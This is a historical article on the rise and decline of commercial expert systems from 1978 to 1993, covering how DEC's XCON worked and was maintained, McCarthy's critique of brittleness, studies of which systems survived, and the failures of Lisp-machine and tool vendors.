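# The Collapse of the Commercial Expert-Systems Boom in the Late 1980s

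## How expert systems worked and why companies bought them, 1978–1986

An expert system is a computer program that makes or recommends decisions in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human specialists, usually written as if-then rules. In the first half of the 1980s, large companies began building them to configure computers, interpret measurements from oil wells and diagnose faulty equipment, and new software firms and makers of special-purpose computers emerged to supply these companies. Between about 1987 and 1993, many of the systems fell out of use, most of the early suppliers failed or changed business, and funding for and interest in artificial intelligence declined. People in the field call such a period an AI winter. Participants and historians still disagree about what caused this one and how extensive it was.

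XCON did more than any other program to start the boom. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker, used it to check and lay out customers' orders. Its author called it R1, but DEC's name for it stuck.

### Rules and the engine that runs them

A rule specifies what the program should conclude or do when certain conditions hold. The rules and the facts they refer to make up the knowledge base. A separate piece of software, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to each case and in what order to use them.

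Programmers had put specialist knowledge into software long before this. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, gave the example of a payroll program that contains a good deal of tax law but can use it only in the ways its programmers planned. If the same law were written as explicit rules, a program could also calculate how two more deductions would change an employee's tax.

Keeping the engine separate from the rules also let developers reuse it. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then removed the medical rules to create Emycin, an engine to which others could add their own rules. The industry called such products expert-system tools, or shells.

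A knowledge engineer filled the empty knowledge base. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the engineer interviewed specialists, wrote candidate rules, and ran them on test cases. The engineer then traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly capable professional.

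The rules did not include the reasons they worked. Mycin linked symptoms to diseases, but as Bobrow and colleagues pointed out, it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. Such systems also usually did not record the limits of their knowledge. They could fail badly, without warning, on cases slightly outside what the rules covered, a weakness called brittleness. Programs that reasoned from first principles existed, but they were too slow for anything except research.

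### One order, step by step

DEC let customers choose from a long list of processors, drives, cables and cabinets, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Its technical editors checked by hand that each order was complete and planned where every part went. This held up production, and three attempts to automate the job had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took it on in December 1978.

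According to McDermott's *R1* (1980), the task involved 420 components with about eight relevant properties each. That makes over 3,300 facts, before counting any rules about how the parts fit together. R1 had a database for those facts, a memory for the rules, and a working memory that started empty and came to hold the parts on the order and the configuration built so far. Its inference engine was part of a rule language called OPS4. The engine repeatedly found every rule whose conditions matched the contents of working memory, picked one, and carried out ("fired") its action. Each action changed working memory, and therefore which rules matched next. Every rule also named a subtask, and only the rules for the current subtask could fire.

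McDermott printed the run for one order of 142 components, a packaged VAX-11/780 computer with a list of extras. Two things were wrong with the order. It had too few disk controllers, and it was short of a regulator, a part of the power supply, for one of its two unibus adaptors. (The unibus is a shared set of wires that connects slower devices to the processor.) The run went roughly like this:

1. R1 split the bundles on the order into separate parts and compared their voltages and frequencies. It found no mismatch and substituted nothing.
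2. The order turned out to contain ten RK07 disk drives and a single controller for them, which could run eight. R1 configured eight drives, left two out, and printed a note that the customer had possibly forgotten a controller.
3. R1 began to fill the processor cabinet. Once a unibus adaptor was in place, it entered the subtask of assigning power supplies.
4. Working memory now held an adaptor in a known position, room for its power supply and a spare supply, but no spare regulator of the type H7101. Those are the conditions of a rule called ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-6. It fired and added an H7101 to the order.
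5. Two rules now matched. A general one puts any available power supply into the free space; a more specific one, for unibus adaptors, puts in the supply and the regulator together. When one match contains everything in another and something more, OPS4 prefers the larger, so the specific rule fired.
6. With nothing left to do there, a rule whose only condition was the subtask itself closed the subtask, and R1 moved on to the next module.

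The printed trace lists subtasks but not individual rules, so steps 4 and 5 are a reconstruction. It is fairly safe because the order included one H7101, the rules require one per adaptor, and R1's list of added parts includes one H7101, along with four other small items. The run took 1,249 rule firings, plus another 342 to print the diagrams.

### Why R1 could usually avoid backtracking

Programs for this sort of problem normally search by backtracking. They try a partial solution, and when they hit a dead end, they go back and try another. McDermott had expected R1 to need rules that tested each proposed step and rejected the bad ones, but he recalled in *The Formative Years*, his 1981 account of the project, that the tests proved unnecessary.

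McDermott gave two conditions under which a program could avoid backtracking. At every step, it must have enough information to tell an acceptable move from an unacceptable one. The decisions must also have an order in which each one affects only those still to be made. R1, for instance, left cabling until last, when it had already settled where everything would go. It took its sequence of subtasks largely from the people who did the job. McDermott noted that novices often made decisions in the wrong order and had to backtrack.

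R1 followed a single path through its rules, which saved an enormous amount of work. McDermott estimated that about three different rules could follow any given rule, and a typical configuration took about 800 rule firings, so trying even a small share of the possible sequences was infeasible. Over 20 sample orders, R1 averaged 1,056 firings, including those for printing the output, and about two and a half minutes of processor time.

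The one exception was placing circuit boards on the unibus, a form of bin packing that nobody knew how to do without search. The boards have an ideal sequence, and R1 had to get as close to it as possible within limits on space and power. R1 drew up a candidate layout and, if the boards did not fit, relaxed the sequence or added another box and tried again. Even here, 18 of the 20 orders needed only one candidate. The other two needed three each, and each rejected candidate used about 281 rule firings.

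McDermott said at the time that it was an open question how far the result would carry over to other work. He later called the VAX task a perfect size. The team had nearly begun with DEC's older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints, and he thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted R1. XCON was therefore an unusually favorable case from which to judge what expert systems could do in general.

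### Getting the knowledge in

McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics, read two manuals, and had a prototype of about 250 rules by April 1979. It handled simple orders correctly but got complex ones wrong. DEC had declined to pay for the prototype but then paid for the rest of the development.

The specialists could easily describe the subtasks, but they found exceptions much harder to describe. They assured McDermott that they had given him all the relevant knowledge, then looked at R1's output and asked how it could have done such a thing. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once somebody had said it. McDermott would find the faulty rule, ask the specialist what he would have done differently and how he would have known to do it, and then either correct the rule or make a copy with an extra condition. Over five months of these corrections, R1's knowledge tripled. McDermott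 found that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

Published counts of R1's early rules differ because they count different things. The 1980 paper lists 772 rules. Of these, 480 contain knowledge about configuring computers, and Haigh uses this number. The other 292 do general chores such as counting parts, closing subtasks and printing the output. The total also changed over time. A rewrite in a newer language, OPS5, cut it to about 500 in 1980, and new functions and corrections had raised it to about 850 by that December.

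In October and November 1979, DEC tested R1 on 50 orders. Six specialists reviewed the output and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these were at a finer level of detail than the human editors worked at. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980. In the conference version of his paper, also titled *R1* (1980), McDermott reported that the system had configured more than 500 orders by the middle of the year.

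Daily use went less smoothly than the test. From May to December 1980 the plants reported problems with about 40% of orders. Wrong or missing rules accounted for roughly two fifths of the problems; the rest were bad component data, typing errors and misunderstandings by the person reporting. McDermott was shocked when the assembly plant complained about how R1 handled incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. R1 added the missing parts, as its sponsors had wanted, but the plant preferred to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest. The team therefore had R1 configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component whose prerequisites were missing.

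By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders, according to Bobrow and colleagues.

### What DEC said it saved

DEC's customers paid after their machines were working, so a forgotten part delayed both the computer and the payment. This made XCON's benefit easy to explain, but it was harder to measure. Time's feature *Technology*, from about 1987, put it at $25 million a year without giving a source. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, but does not say when DEC made it. The related system may be XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components and passed the order on to XCON.

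Both figures presumably come from DEC, the only party with the accounts. The larger one covers two programs, which may explain part of the gap. Neither comes with a breakdown, and it is unclear whether either is net of the cost of building and running the systems. That cost was considerable. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account from DEC, thought maintenance was probably the most expensive part of any expert system.

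For several years, Time wrote, XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. They still found it persuasive, because specialists were scarce and expensive and XCON did a job that ordinary programming had failed to automate. Polit dates the wave of corporate interest to around 1982. Schlumberger, the oil-services company, had a system for interpreting oil-well data, and Xerox started one in 1984 to help engineers design the paper paths in copiers. By about 1987, IBM had 50 systems running and Du Pont had 200.

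### Tools and Lisp machines

Start-ups sold the software and expertise that a company needed to build a system like XCON. Software Memories' *AI memories* names Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group as the "four horsemen" of the business. Feigenbaum helped to found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and McDermott helped to found Carnegie Group. Teknowledge sold training, consulting and two shells in the Emycin line, S.1 and M.1. IntelliCorp's KEE, Inference's ART and Carnegie Group's Knowledge Craft were larger toolkits that combined rules with frames (structured descriptions of a type of object, with default values). The main customers were big companies and government contractors that were setting up AI groups. Most of the systems they built were much smaller than XCON. According to Software Memories, a good tool could easily handle hundreds of rules, and few systems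 ever reached the thousands.

Smaller firms sold services or systems for a single trade. Peter Hart, who co-founded one of them, Syntelligence, in 1983, remembered that a new company seemed to form every week.

Many of the toolkits ran at first on Lisp machines, workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made little else. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold their own models alongside their other products. The buyers were research laboratories, corporate AI groups and military contractors.

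Lisp seemed to need its own hardware because its programs put a heavy load on ordinary computers. A Lisp program does not fix in advance what type of data each variable will hold, so the machine has to check types while the program runs. The program also constantly creates and discards small pieces of data, and the system has to find and reclaim the memory they occupied. Ordinary processors had no circuits for these tasks, and on a shared computer many users competed for the same memory. A Lisp machine gave one person a processor designed for these operations, plenty of memory and a large screen with windows. That suited what Bobrow and colleagues called exploratory programming, in which developers work out what a program should do while writing it.

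R1 had speed problems early on. Its engine was written in Lisp, and by August 1980, larger orders and a move from a PDP-10 to a VAX had lengthened the average run to about 15 minutes. DEC wanted runs of less than two minutes. Charles Forgy, the main designer of OPS, rewrote the interpreter in BLISS, a conventional systems language, and timing studies suggested that a run would take about 1.5 minutes on the same VAX. Bobrow and colleagues thought that the cheap Lisp machines of 1986 might have made the rewrite unnecessary. But the timing studies also suggest that specialized hardware may not have been needed, since new software alone was expected to make R1 about ten times faster on a general-purpose computer.

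### Public money

Governments played a large part in the boom. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had sponsored the research behind OPS4, so XCON relied partly on publicly funded work. Governments spent much more after 1982, when Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build computers that could reason and that people could address in ordinary language.

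Feigenbaum used the Japanese project to argue for American spending. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), written with Pamela McCorduck, he warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national effort in knowledge systems comparable to the space shuttle. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, judges the campaign hugely successful. Britain set up the Alvey programme, and Europe set up a joint research initiative called ESPRIT.

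DARPA launched its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and justified it to Congress by promising direct military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as one test case. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. R1's history only partly supported this assumption. Faster processing had shortened its runs, but many of its errors came from conditions the specialists had not thought to mention, which developers found only by processing more orders and asking more questions.

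Laboratories and contractors used DARPA money to buy Lisp machines and tools, so the programme supported the suppliers as well as the research. By 1984 the field's main American conference was starting to feel like a trade show, and anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could expect a well-paid job.

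## What it took to keep the systems working, 1984–1992

When Carnegie Mellon delivered XCON in 1980, DEC formed a group to correct and extend its rules, made up mostly of engineers who knew little about AI. According to Polit, nobody in the group knew OPS4. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON on their own. DEC then had to train more people for XSEL, because the XCON group had no time for a second system. The company later set up a formal programme with a fourteen-week course in AI followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, so it took roughly a year to train someone to support existing systems.

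### Twelve rules a day

XCON had about 1,000 rules when DEC's group took over and 2,500 when Polit described it in 1984. In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues put the number at about 3,500, which was probably a little out of date when published, and the work done since the prototype at more than 50 person-years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987.

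Bobrow and colleagues also sorted some 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. Slightly under 40% made major refinements to XCON's knowledge, and another 10% made small improvements to its output. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the task itself, for example to the floor layout of racks. So roughly half of the rules expanded XCON's job, and would have been needed even if the first version had been flawless.

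DEC also had to keep revising its existing rules. Soloway and colleagues reported that about 50% of them changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day. This figure is rough, since a maintainer might have changed the same rule several times. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. At 40%, that would be about 10 rules every working day.

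Much of this turnover came from DEC's product line and would have been a problem for any program that did the same job. Wright's team built a configurator called PROSE for AT&T's telephone equipment, and some of those products changed almost as fast as DEC's. The team could not choose when to update it, because a configurator that lags behind the catalogue cannot produce valid orders for the new products. Bobrow and colleagues thought that DEC's three earlier attempts had failed partly because conventional programs were so hard to change, a difficulty that rules were supposed to remove.

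### Why one change could disturb other rules

Each rule was supposed to stand alone, so that a maintainer could add or change one without touching the rest. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report for managers at its British member companies, recommended expert systems for decisions whose rules were complex, imprecise and changed quickly. Soloway and colleagues published their account of XCON's difficulties the same year.

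XCON's rules all read and changed the same working memory, so two rules could depend on each other even though neither mentioned the other.

In the power-supply step described earlier, the more specific rule took precedence and installed a supply and a regulator together. If DEC then released a new unibus adaptor, a maintainer might write a still more specific rule for it that installed the right supply but left out the regulator. The new rule would take precedence and the space would then be full, so the older rule would no longer match and the regulator would never be installed. Maintainers would be unlikely to look for the fault in the older rule, because it would still be correct and nobody would have changed it.

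More rules meant many more chances for this kind of accident. The 772 rules of 1980 make about 300,000 possible pairs, while 6,200 rules make about 19 million. Nearly all of those pairs must have been harmless, especially since only the rules for the current subtask could fire. But a maintainer could not find the harmful pairs just by reading the rule that had changed.

A commenter on Software Memories who had helped move XCON from Carnegie Mellon to DEC described the early version of the problem. McDermott would visit DEC, learn some new rules and add them, and the program would go into an endless loop. Finding the cause took hours with the poor debugging tools of the time, and then another loop would appear. The developers eventually added a counter that the rules advanced as they ran and that every rule depended on, which forced the rules into a fixed order. The commenter thought this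 gave up the main promise of the method, that the engine would choose the best rule by itself. This is one person's memory of events long past, but it fits with R1's use of subtasks, which also controlled the order.

### RIME and the cost of upkeep

Soloway and colleagues called XCON's performance satisfactory but said the system was becoming harder and harder to change. In response, DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

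In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) drew on the 1987 evaluation to explain why the old rules were hard for later developers to understand and modify. The original developers usually had not specified what function each rule performed. A condition in an XCON rule might reflect a fact about a cabinet, or it might only make the rule fire at the right moment.

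RIME was meant to give the rules more structure. Wright and colleagues report that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules, and each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier while DEC was still writing the new version, so they could not yet measure any savings.

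AT&T moved further from XCON's kind of rule with PROSE, which stored product knowledge as descriptions of a valid product. For instance, two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots on one type of shelf, so the knowledge base limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. That limit holds no matter when the program applies it. The language also checked new descriptions for contradictions and caught many mistakes before anyone used the system. Wright and colleagues were describing their own product, but they had read DEC's history closely and chose a different design because of it.

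By 1989, DEC had 59 technical employees maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Even at $150,000 each per year including overheads, which is probably too high, they would have cost about $9 million, well below the $25 million to $40 million in published estimates of DEC's annual savings. Bobrow and colleagues also thought the maintenance was expensive but very worthwhile, and had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months.

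Few other companies could have justified their maintenance costs the same way. DEC spread its costs over 80,000 orders by 1986, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. A firm whose system used a few hundred rules to advise a few dozen employees still needed someone who understood the rules. Haigh points out that companies had bought these systems to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain them, at wages driven up by a shortage of AI specialists.

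The maintenance burden also depended on the field. The knowledge in Dendral, an early program that worked out chemical structures, was fairly static, but legal systems were much harder to maintain. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) argued that legislatures amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals, and that the resulting maintenance problems had limited the practical use of legal expert systems.

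### Brittleness

Brittleness is a separate problem from the cost of upkeep, since a program can be fully up to date and still be brittle.

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their planned scope and usually did not detect when they had reached their limits. His main example was Mycin. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, omitting treatment for the diarrhea. The tetracycline would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

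McCarthy's description of Mycin suggests why its recommendation for cholera did not account for the risk that the patient would die before the treatment worked. The program's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for a patient, an illness or a death. Mycin therefore had no way to represent that risk, and its recommendation for cholera looked just like its good ones.

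McCarthy also described a failure caused only by a lack of upkeep. Mycin was finished before scientists understood the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, so if a doctor typed in its name, the program replied that it did not recognize the response. In this case the doctor could at least see that something was missing, and a knowledge engineer could have added it.

Within its field, Mycin scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. Yet nobody had put it into regular use. McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell Mycin to doctors for their microcomputers. Some would have accepted it if there were a way to keep it up to date. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

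McCarthy left the question open. He expected a doctor to notice the diarrhea and look elsewhere for a treatment, and he suspected that the critics, like programmers, tended to assume users are idiots. When an audience member pressed him, McCarthy replied that many useful things could be done without common sense, and he counted Mycin among them.

XCON's users were in a safer position than Mycin's would have been. If XCON got an unusual order wrong, workers at the plant would probably find out when they tried to build the computer. They reported the problem and somebody fixed the rule, so DEC could deal with much of the system's brittleness through maintenance.

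### Which systems lasted

XCON and Mycin were both unusual. Gill's *Early Expert Systems* (1995) is the best source on the commercial systems of the period more generally. Gill took systems from a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987, traced them through a telephone survey, and gathered detailed information on each one. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving. If all of them were thriving in 1987, about one in five of those remaining was lost each year.

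The study's design is strong because the catalogue fixed the list of systems before anyone knew how they would turn out. But the systems Gill could not trace were probably more likely to have been abandoned than to be still in use, so the true survival rate may be below a third. Some of the listed systems may never have amounted to much, since Gill noted that many well-publicized applications had proved to be pure hype. Companies also abandon ordinary software, so the losses alone do not show that expert systems were worse.

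Gill found that many systems were short-lived, apparently mainly because users did not accept them, the company could not keep their developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities shifted. He concluded that failure to meet technical or economic goals did not account for their short lives.

According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC almost canceled XCON three times because the words "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. They also described Darn, a Xerox prototype that helped technicians diagnose a troublesome disk unit. Three months into the work, outside events interrupted the project for another three. When it resumed, Xerox had replaced the disk with a model that technicians could repair by swapping a single circuit board, so nobody needed Darn anymore.

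Gill did not find that poor technical performance explained what happened to the systems in the catalogue, which counts against the common explanation that most of them failed because they were brittle. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, also emphasized people and management. They advised companies to shape users' expectations, choose human specialists more carefully and understand how a system would affect its users' jobs, although they also wanted tools to be better matched to problems.

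Brittleness may still have played a part. A catalogue of commercial applications would leave out programs that were too brittle to leave the laboratory, as some specialists thought Mycin was. "Lack of user acceptance" could also have had a technical cause, since people stop using a program after it gives them a few absurd answers. And Gill presumably relied on people who had worked on the systems or managed them, and they may have found it easier to blame a reorganization than their own rules.

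Managerial and technical causes are especially hard to separate in maintenance. Losing a developer does far more damage if nobody else can understand the rules, a difficulty that Yen and colleagues described. Software Memories, whose author dealt with AI vendors in the 1980s, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules first among the technical reasons for the industry's failure, and does not list brittleness. The commenter who had worked on XCON said that expert systems for diagnosing computer network faults in the mid-1990s gave absurd answers to problems slightly outside their knowledge and were far too slow. The commenter worked for a competitor, but this is a plausible example of a product losing its market because of brittleness.

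On balance, the evidence suggests that upkeep, rather than brittleness, was the main reason companies abandoned systems already in use. Brittleness probably did more than upkeep to limit which systems were put to use at all.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, published in Interfaces in 1996, gives a much more favorable picture. It found 440 expert systems described as in use in publications from those years. Of the papers, 97% had come out since 1986. Many reported that tasks which had taken days now took hours or even seconds, and the survey concludes that expert systems had become indispensable to effective management.

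The survey shows that companies put many systems to use, but not how many lasted. People write articles about projects that worked, often soon after launch and often about systems they built themselves. The 440 could therefore include a system described in 1988 and switched off in 1990, but would omit one that failed quietly. Gill's method could detect both kinds of failure for systems in the catalogue.

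The published record also misses successes, so the true number could be higher than 440. According to Time, IBM and Du Pont alone had 250 systems running in about 1987. Some companies also had good reason to keep quiet. Software Memories describes a small conference in 1984 where a man from United Airlines said that an in-house pricing system was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The writer assumed he had misspoken, though others there took him seriously, and United did not let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time.

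*The use of expert systems in business transformation* reports a survey of British organizations, which made very little use of expert systems and often used the ones they had for routine work. Because the survey asked organizations directly, it avoids the bias toward published successes.

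## Which parts of the market fell, 1987–1993, and what happened to AI funding

Suppliers began to fail while customers were still deploying new expert systems. Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) filed for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987, and Symbolics, its larger rival, survived until January 1993. But companies that sold expert-system tools for mainframes roughly doubled their income from those tools in 1989.

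### The Lisp machine makers

Phillips (1999) reconstructed the companies' histories from press reports and more than twenty interviews, many of them with people who had worked in the industry. *If It Works, It's Not AI* was her thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where both LMI and Symbolics originated.

LMI was always financially weak. In 1980, its first year, it sold about a dozen machines at $100,000 each, and by the end of 1983 it had sold only 23. Sales reached $10 million in 1984, but the company had not made a profit since 1980, and by November 1985 investors had put in $40 million. Texas Instruments, which bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, became a dangerous competitor. It lost patience with LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and brought out its own machine. Texas Instruments could afford to lose money on Lisp machines, and it won an order for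 400 from an MIT laboratory at a price neither LMI nor Symbolics could match.

Symbolics was far bigger than LMI. An estimate from August 1986, which must have been partly a projection, put that year's market for Lisp machines at $200 million, with 58% (about $116 million) going to Symbolics and 13% (about $26 million) to LMI.

A maker of specialized computers can charge a premium only while general-purpose machines are clearly worse at the same job. Makers of general-purpose processors had larger research budgets, and their chips were catching up. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to about 1987, but a competing Sun workstation still cost about half as much. (Phillips also gives a Symbolics price of $25,000–30,000, perhaps for a cheaper model.)

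Lisp also came to run well on those workstations, partly because in 1983 Symbolics laid off a group of programmers who were writing a version of Lisp for ordinary hardware. They helped found Lucid, and by January 1990 Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC all supported Lucid's Lisp. Tom Knight, who had helped design the original MIT Lisp machine and then joined Symbolics, thought programmers were still much more productive on a Symbolics computer. But by 1987 it seemed that everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already had one.

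Corporate computing departments might have become the next customers, but they preferred to buy from one or two hardware makers, and few of their programmers knew Lisp. Their data was in mainframe databases, which an expert system on a Lisp machine could reach only through extra software. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Feigenbaum recalled trying to take IntelliCorp's tool from Shell's research group to its main computing department. He said the people there thought he was crazy to suggest putting Lisp on the company's machine.

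Symbolics made its position worse by signing ten-year leases in 1986 on offices it soon did not need. Its chairman and its president disagreed about whether to design new hardware, took the argument to the board, and both resigned. A new chief executive took over in 1988 and cut the staff to 450. The company began selling its processor as an add-on for Macintoshes and Sun workstations, and for a while it made a profit again. It filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 1993. Xerox had closed its Lisp spin-off in 1989, and Texas Instruments had dropped its Lisp machines in 1991.

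The price of the hardware cannot be the whole explanation, because demand for Lisp was also small on cheaper computers, and companies that sold it for those machines did badly too. Lucid's revenue never rose above $5 million, and the company eventually ran out of cash. Gold Hill, which sold a $495 Lisp for personal computers, had 85 employees at its height and about ten after layoffs in March 1990.

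### What became of the four main tool companies

All four of the best-known tool companies survived into the late 1990s in some form, but none still earned most of its revenue from general-purpose tools.

Teknowledge fared worst. It went public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualized operating earnings. Its $12,000 product, M.1, was incompatible with its more powerful S.1, so a customer who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite the whole system. Cheap competitors such as Paperback Software's $99 VP-Expert then took sales at the low end of the market. In 1988 Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million, and around the end of that year it merged with American Cimflex, a maker of manufacturing systems that also had financial problems. The merged company did not make a profit until 1994.

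IntelliCorp stayed with Lisp longer and, at first, did better. It earned almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, but that was its last profitable year of the period. In 1990 it bought a newer tool, Kappa, and began to play down KEE, its main product. Customers, unsure what to buy, stopped buying. A deal to sell the company for $34 million fell through in November 1991, when the buyer announced an unexpected loss.

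Consulting brought in most of Inference's revenue and all of its profit from 1988 to 1990. The company's best-known system helped American Express decide whether to approve credit-card purchases, with an estimated annual return of 45–67% from productivity savings alone. Inference later found a better market in software for customer-service call centers, and that part of the company went public in 1995.

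Carnegie Group had always resembled a consulting firm. Custom work made up 90% of its revenue in 1986 and still made up 70% in 1990. By 1989 the company had never posted a profit. It became profitable under new management, but in 1992 it lost its defense business, which was 40% of its revenue. The British company Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998.

### Did the whole market collapse in 1987?

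In *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), Paul Harmon, editor of a monthly newsletter for managers and developers, estimated what vendors earned from selling tools in the United States. His figures are in millions of dollars and exclude consulting.

| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (projected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, for PCs and Macintoshes | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
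| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Mainframe | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Lisp-based | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| For one type of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 67.5 | 80.5 | 108.5 |

The total rose by about 19% in 1989, and mainframe tools provided most of the increase. Lisp-based tools rose only slightly, and even that rise is doubtful, because Harmon had moved two more products into the category since the year before. Income from small tools fell by about 40%. VP-Expert doubled its sales to some 60,000 copies, but its price was so low that they brought in little money.

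Harmon did not claim much precision. He asked vendors for their sales, added what he had heard in conversation and read elsewhere, and adjusted the numbers until they were more or less consistent. For mid-sized tools, the figures in his text, $23.5 million for 1988 and about $30 million for 1989, differ from those in his table. With the text's figures the total would have grown by 27%, so it grew either way. Figures from Ovum, another research firm, were about twice as high. Harmon thought Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licenses, which let a customer make many copies for one price.

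If Harmon was even roughly right, the tool market as a whole was growing in 1989, and the claim that it collapsed in 1987 is wrong or at least badly incomplete. He also reported that several vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988, and because his table begins in 1988, it doesn't rule out a fall in 1987. Phillips gives sales of $74 million for the expert-systems market in 1985. If that figure counts roughly the same things, the market was no bigger in 1988 than in 1985. In 1986 forecasters had expected it to reach $800 million by 1990, so a company that had hired and borrowed for that growth could fail even if the market didn't shrink.

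Harmon's total for 1990 was only a projection, and the evidence for what followed is indirect. AICorp, one of the two leading sellers of mainframe tools, raised $21.4 million from the public in June 1990. Two years later it merged with the other leader, Aion, and by 1995 the combined company had moved into data warehousing. Harmon's own newsletter had dropped "expert systems" from its title by December 1990. At the 2018 meeting he said that the sellers of PC and mainframe tools had faded at about the same time as everyone else. His recollection came almost thirty years later and included no date, but it deserves some weight because he had been so confident about mainframe tools in 1990. Most likely, the Lisp companies and some small PC vendors declined first, between about 1987 and 1989, and the rest of the tool market weakened in the early 1990s.

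Peter Hart blamed the recession, rather than AI, for the failure of Syntelligence, which sold risk-assessment software to banks and insurers. His account is in another transcript from the meeting, also titled *AI* (Computer History Museum, 2018). In January 1990 the company had enough cash to last a year without a sale. It sold nothing that year, which Hart attributed to the recession hitting financial companies especially hard, and he closed the business in early 1991. A founder has reasons to prefer that explanation, but a recession would certainly have hurt a firm that needed approval from a bank's top management for every sale.

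Neuron Data did well with much the same technology. It wrote its tool in C, a conventional programming language, and launched it on the Macintosh at a price its co-founder remembered as about $2,500. The company was soon profitable and went public in 2000.

### Why so many suppliers struggled

Phillips blames management first. Many founders came from universities, where they had built prototypes for DARPA and had never had to sell anything. Teknowledge's salesmen, for instance, demonstrated M.1 to large corporations with a program that chose wine to go with dinner. Plenty of similar evidence helps explain why particular companies failed when they did, but bad management is a weaker explanation for the decline of the whole industry. Harmon pointed out at the 2018 meeting that the market for PC and mainframe tools also faded, even though the people selling them were not academics.

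The expert-systems companies wanted to sell software because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make, whereas a consulting firm can grow only by hiring. But most customers could not build a working system from a tool without a lot of help. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, recalled that customers of its tool, ART, usually began by turning off the advanced features because they did not understand them. So the companies did the consulting anyway, while their investors pressed them for more products.

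Software that needs consultants can still sell, though. Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp, noted in the Computer History Museum transcript that large customers of the business-software company SAP spend several times the price of the software to install it. They pay because they think they need the result. Few companies felt that way about expert systems, especially once they had seen how much work it took to maintain the rules.

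The evidence that relying on Lisp hurt expert-systems companies is mixed. Inference and Neuron Data benefited from selling software that ran on ordinary computers. But Phillips lists Teknowledge among the companies that suffered for switching late, even though by her own account it announced the switch at the end of 1985, before any other major expert-systems firm. Teknowledge then did worse than IntelliCorp, which kept Lisp. Leaving Lisp gave companies access to corporate computing departments but did not create demand for the product there.

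Dependence on DARPA exposed the companies to cuts and probably also misled them about demand. Brad Allen of Inference remembered that sales reached a million dollars a month almost as soon as the company began shipping. He later thought this was an illusion, because nearly all the buyers were early adopters and federal money had inflated demand. Inference had weaker ties to DARPA than its rivals did, so it had to look for commercial customers sooner.

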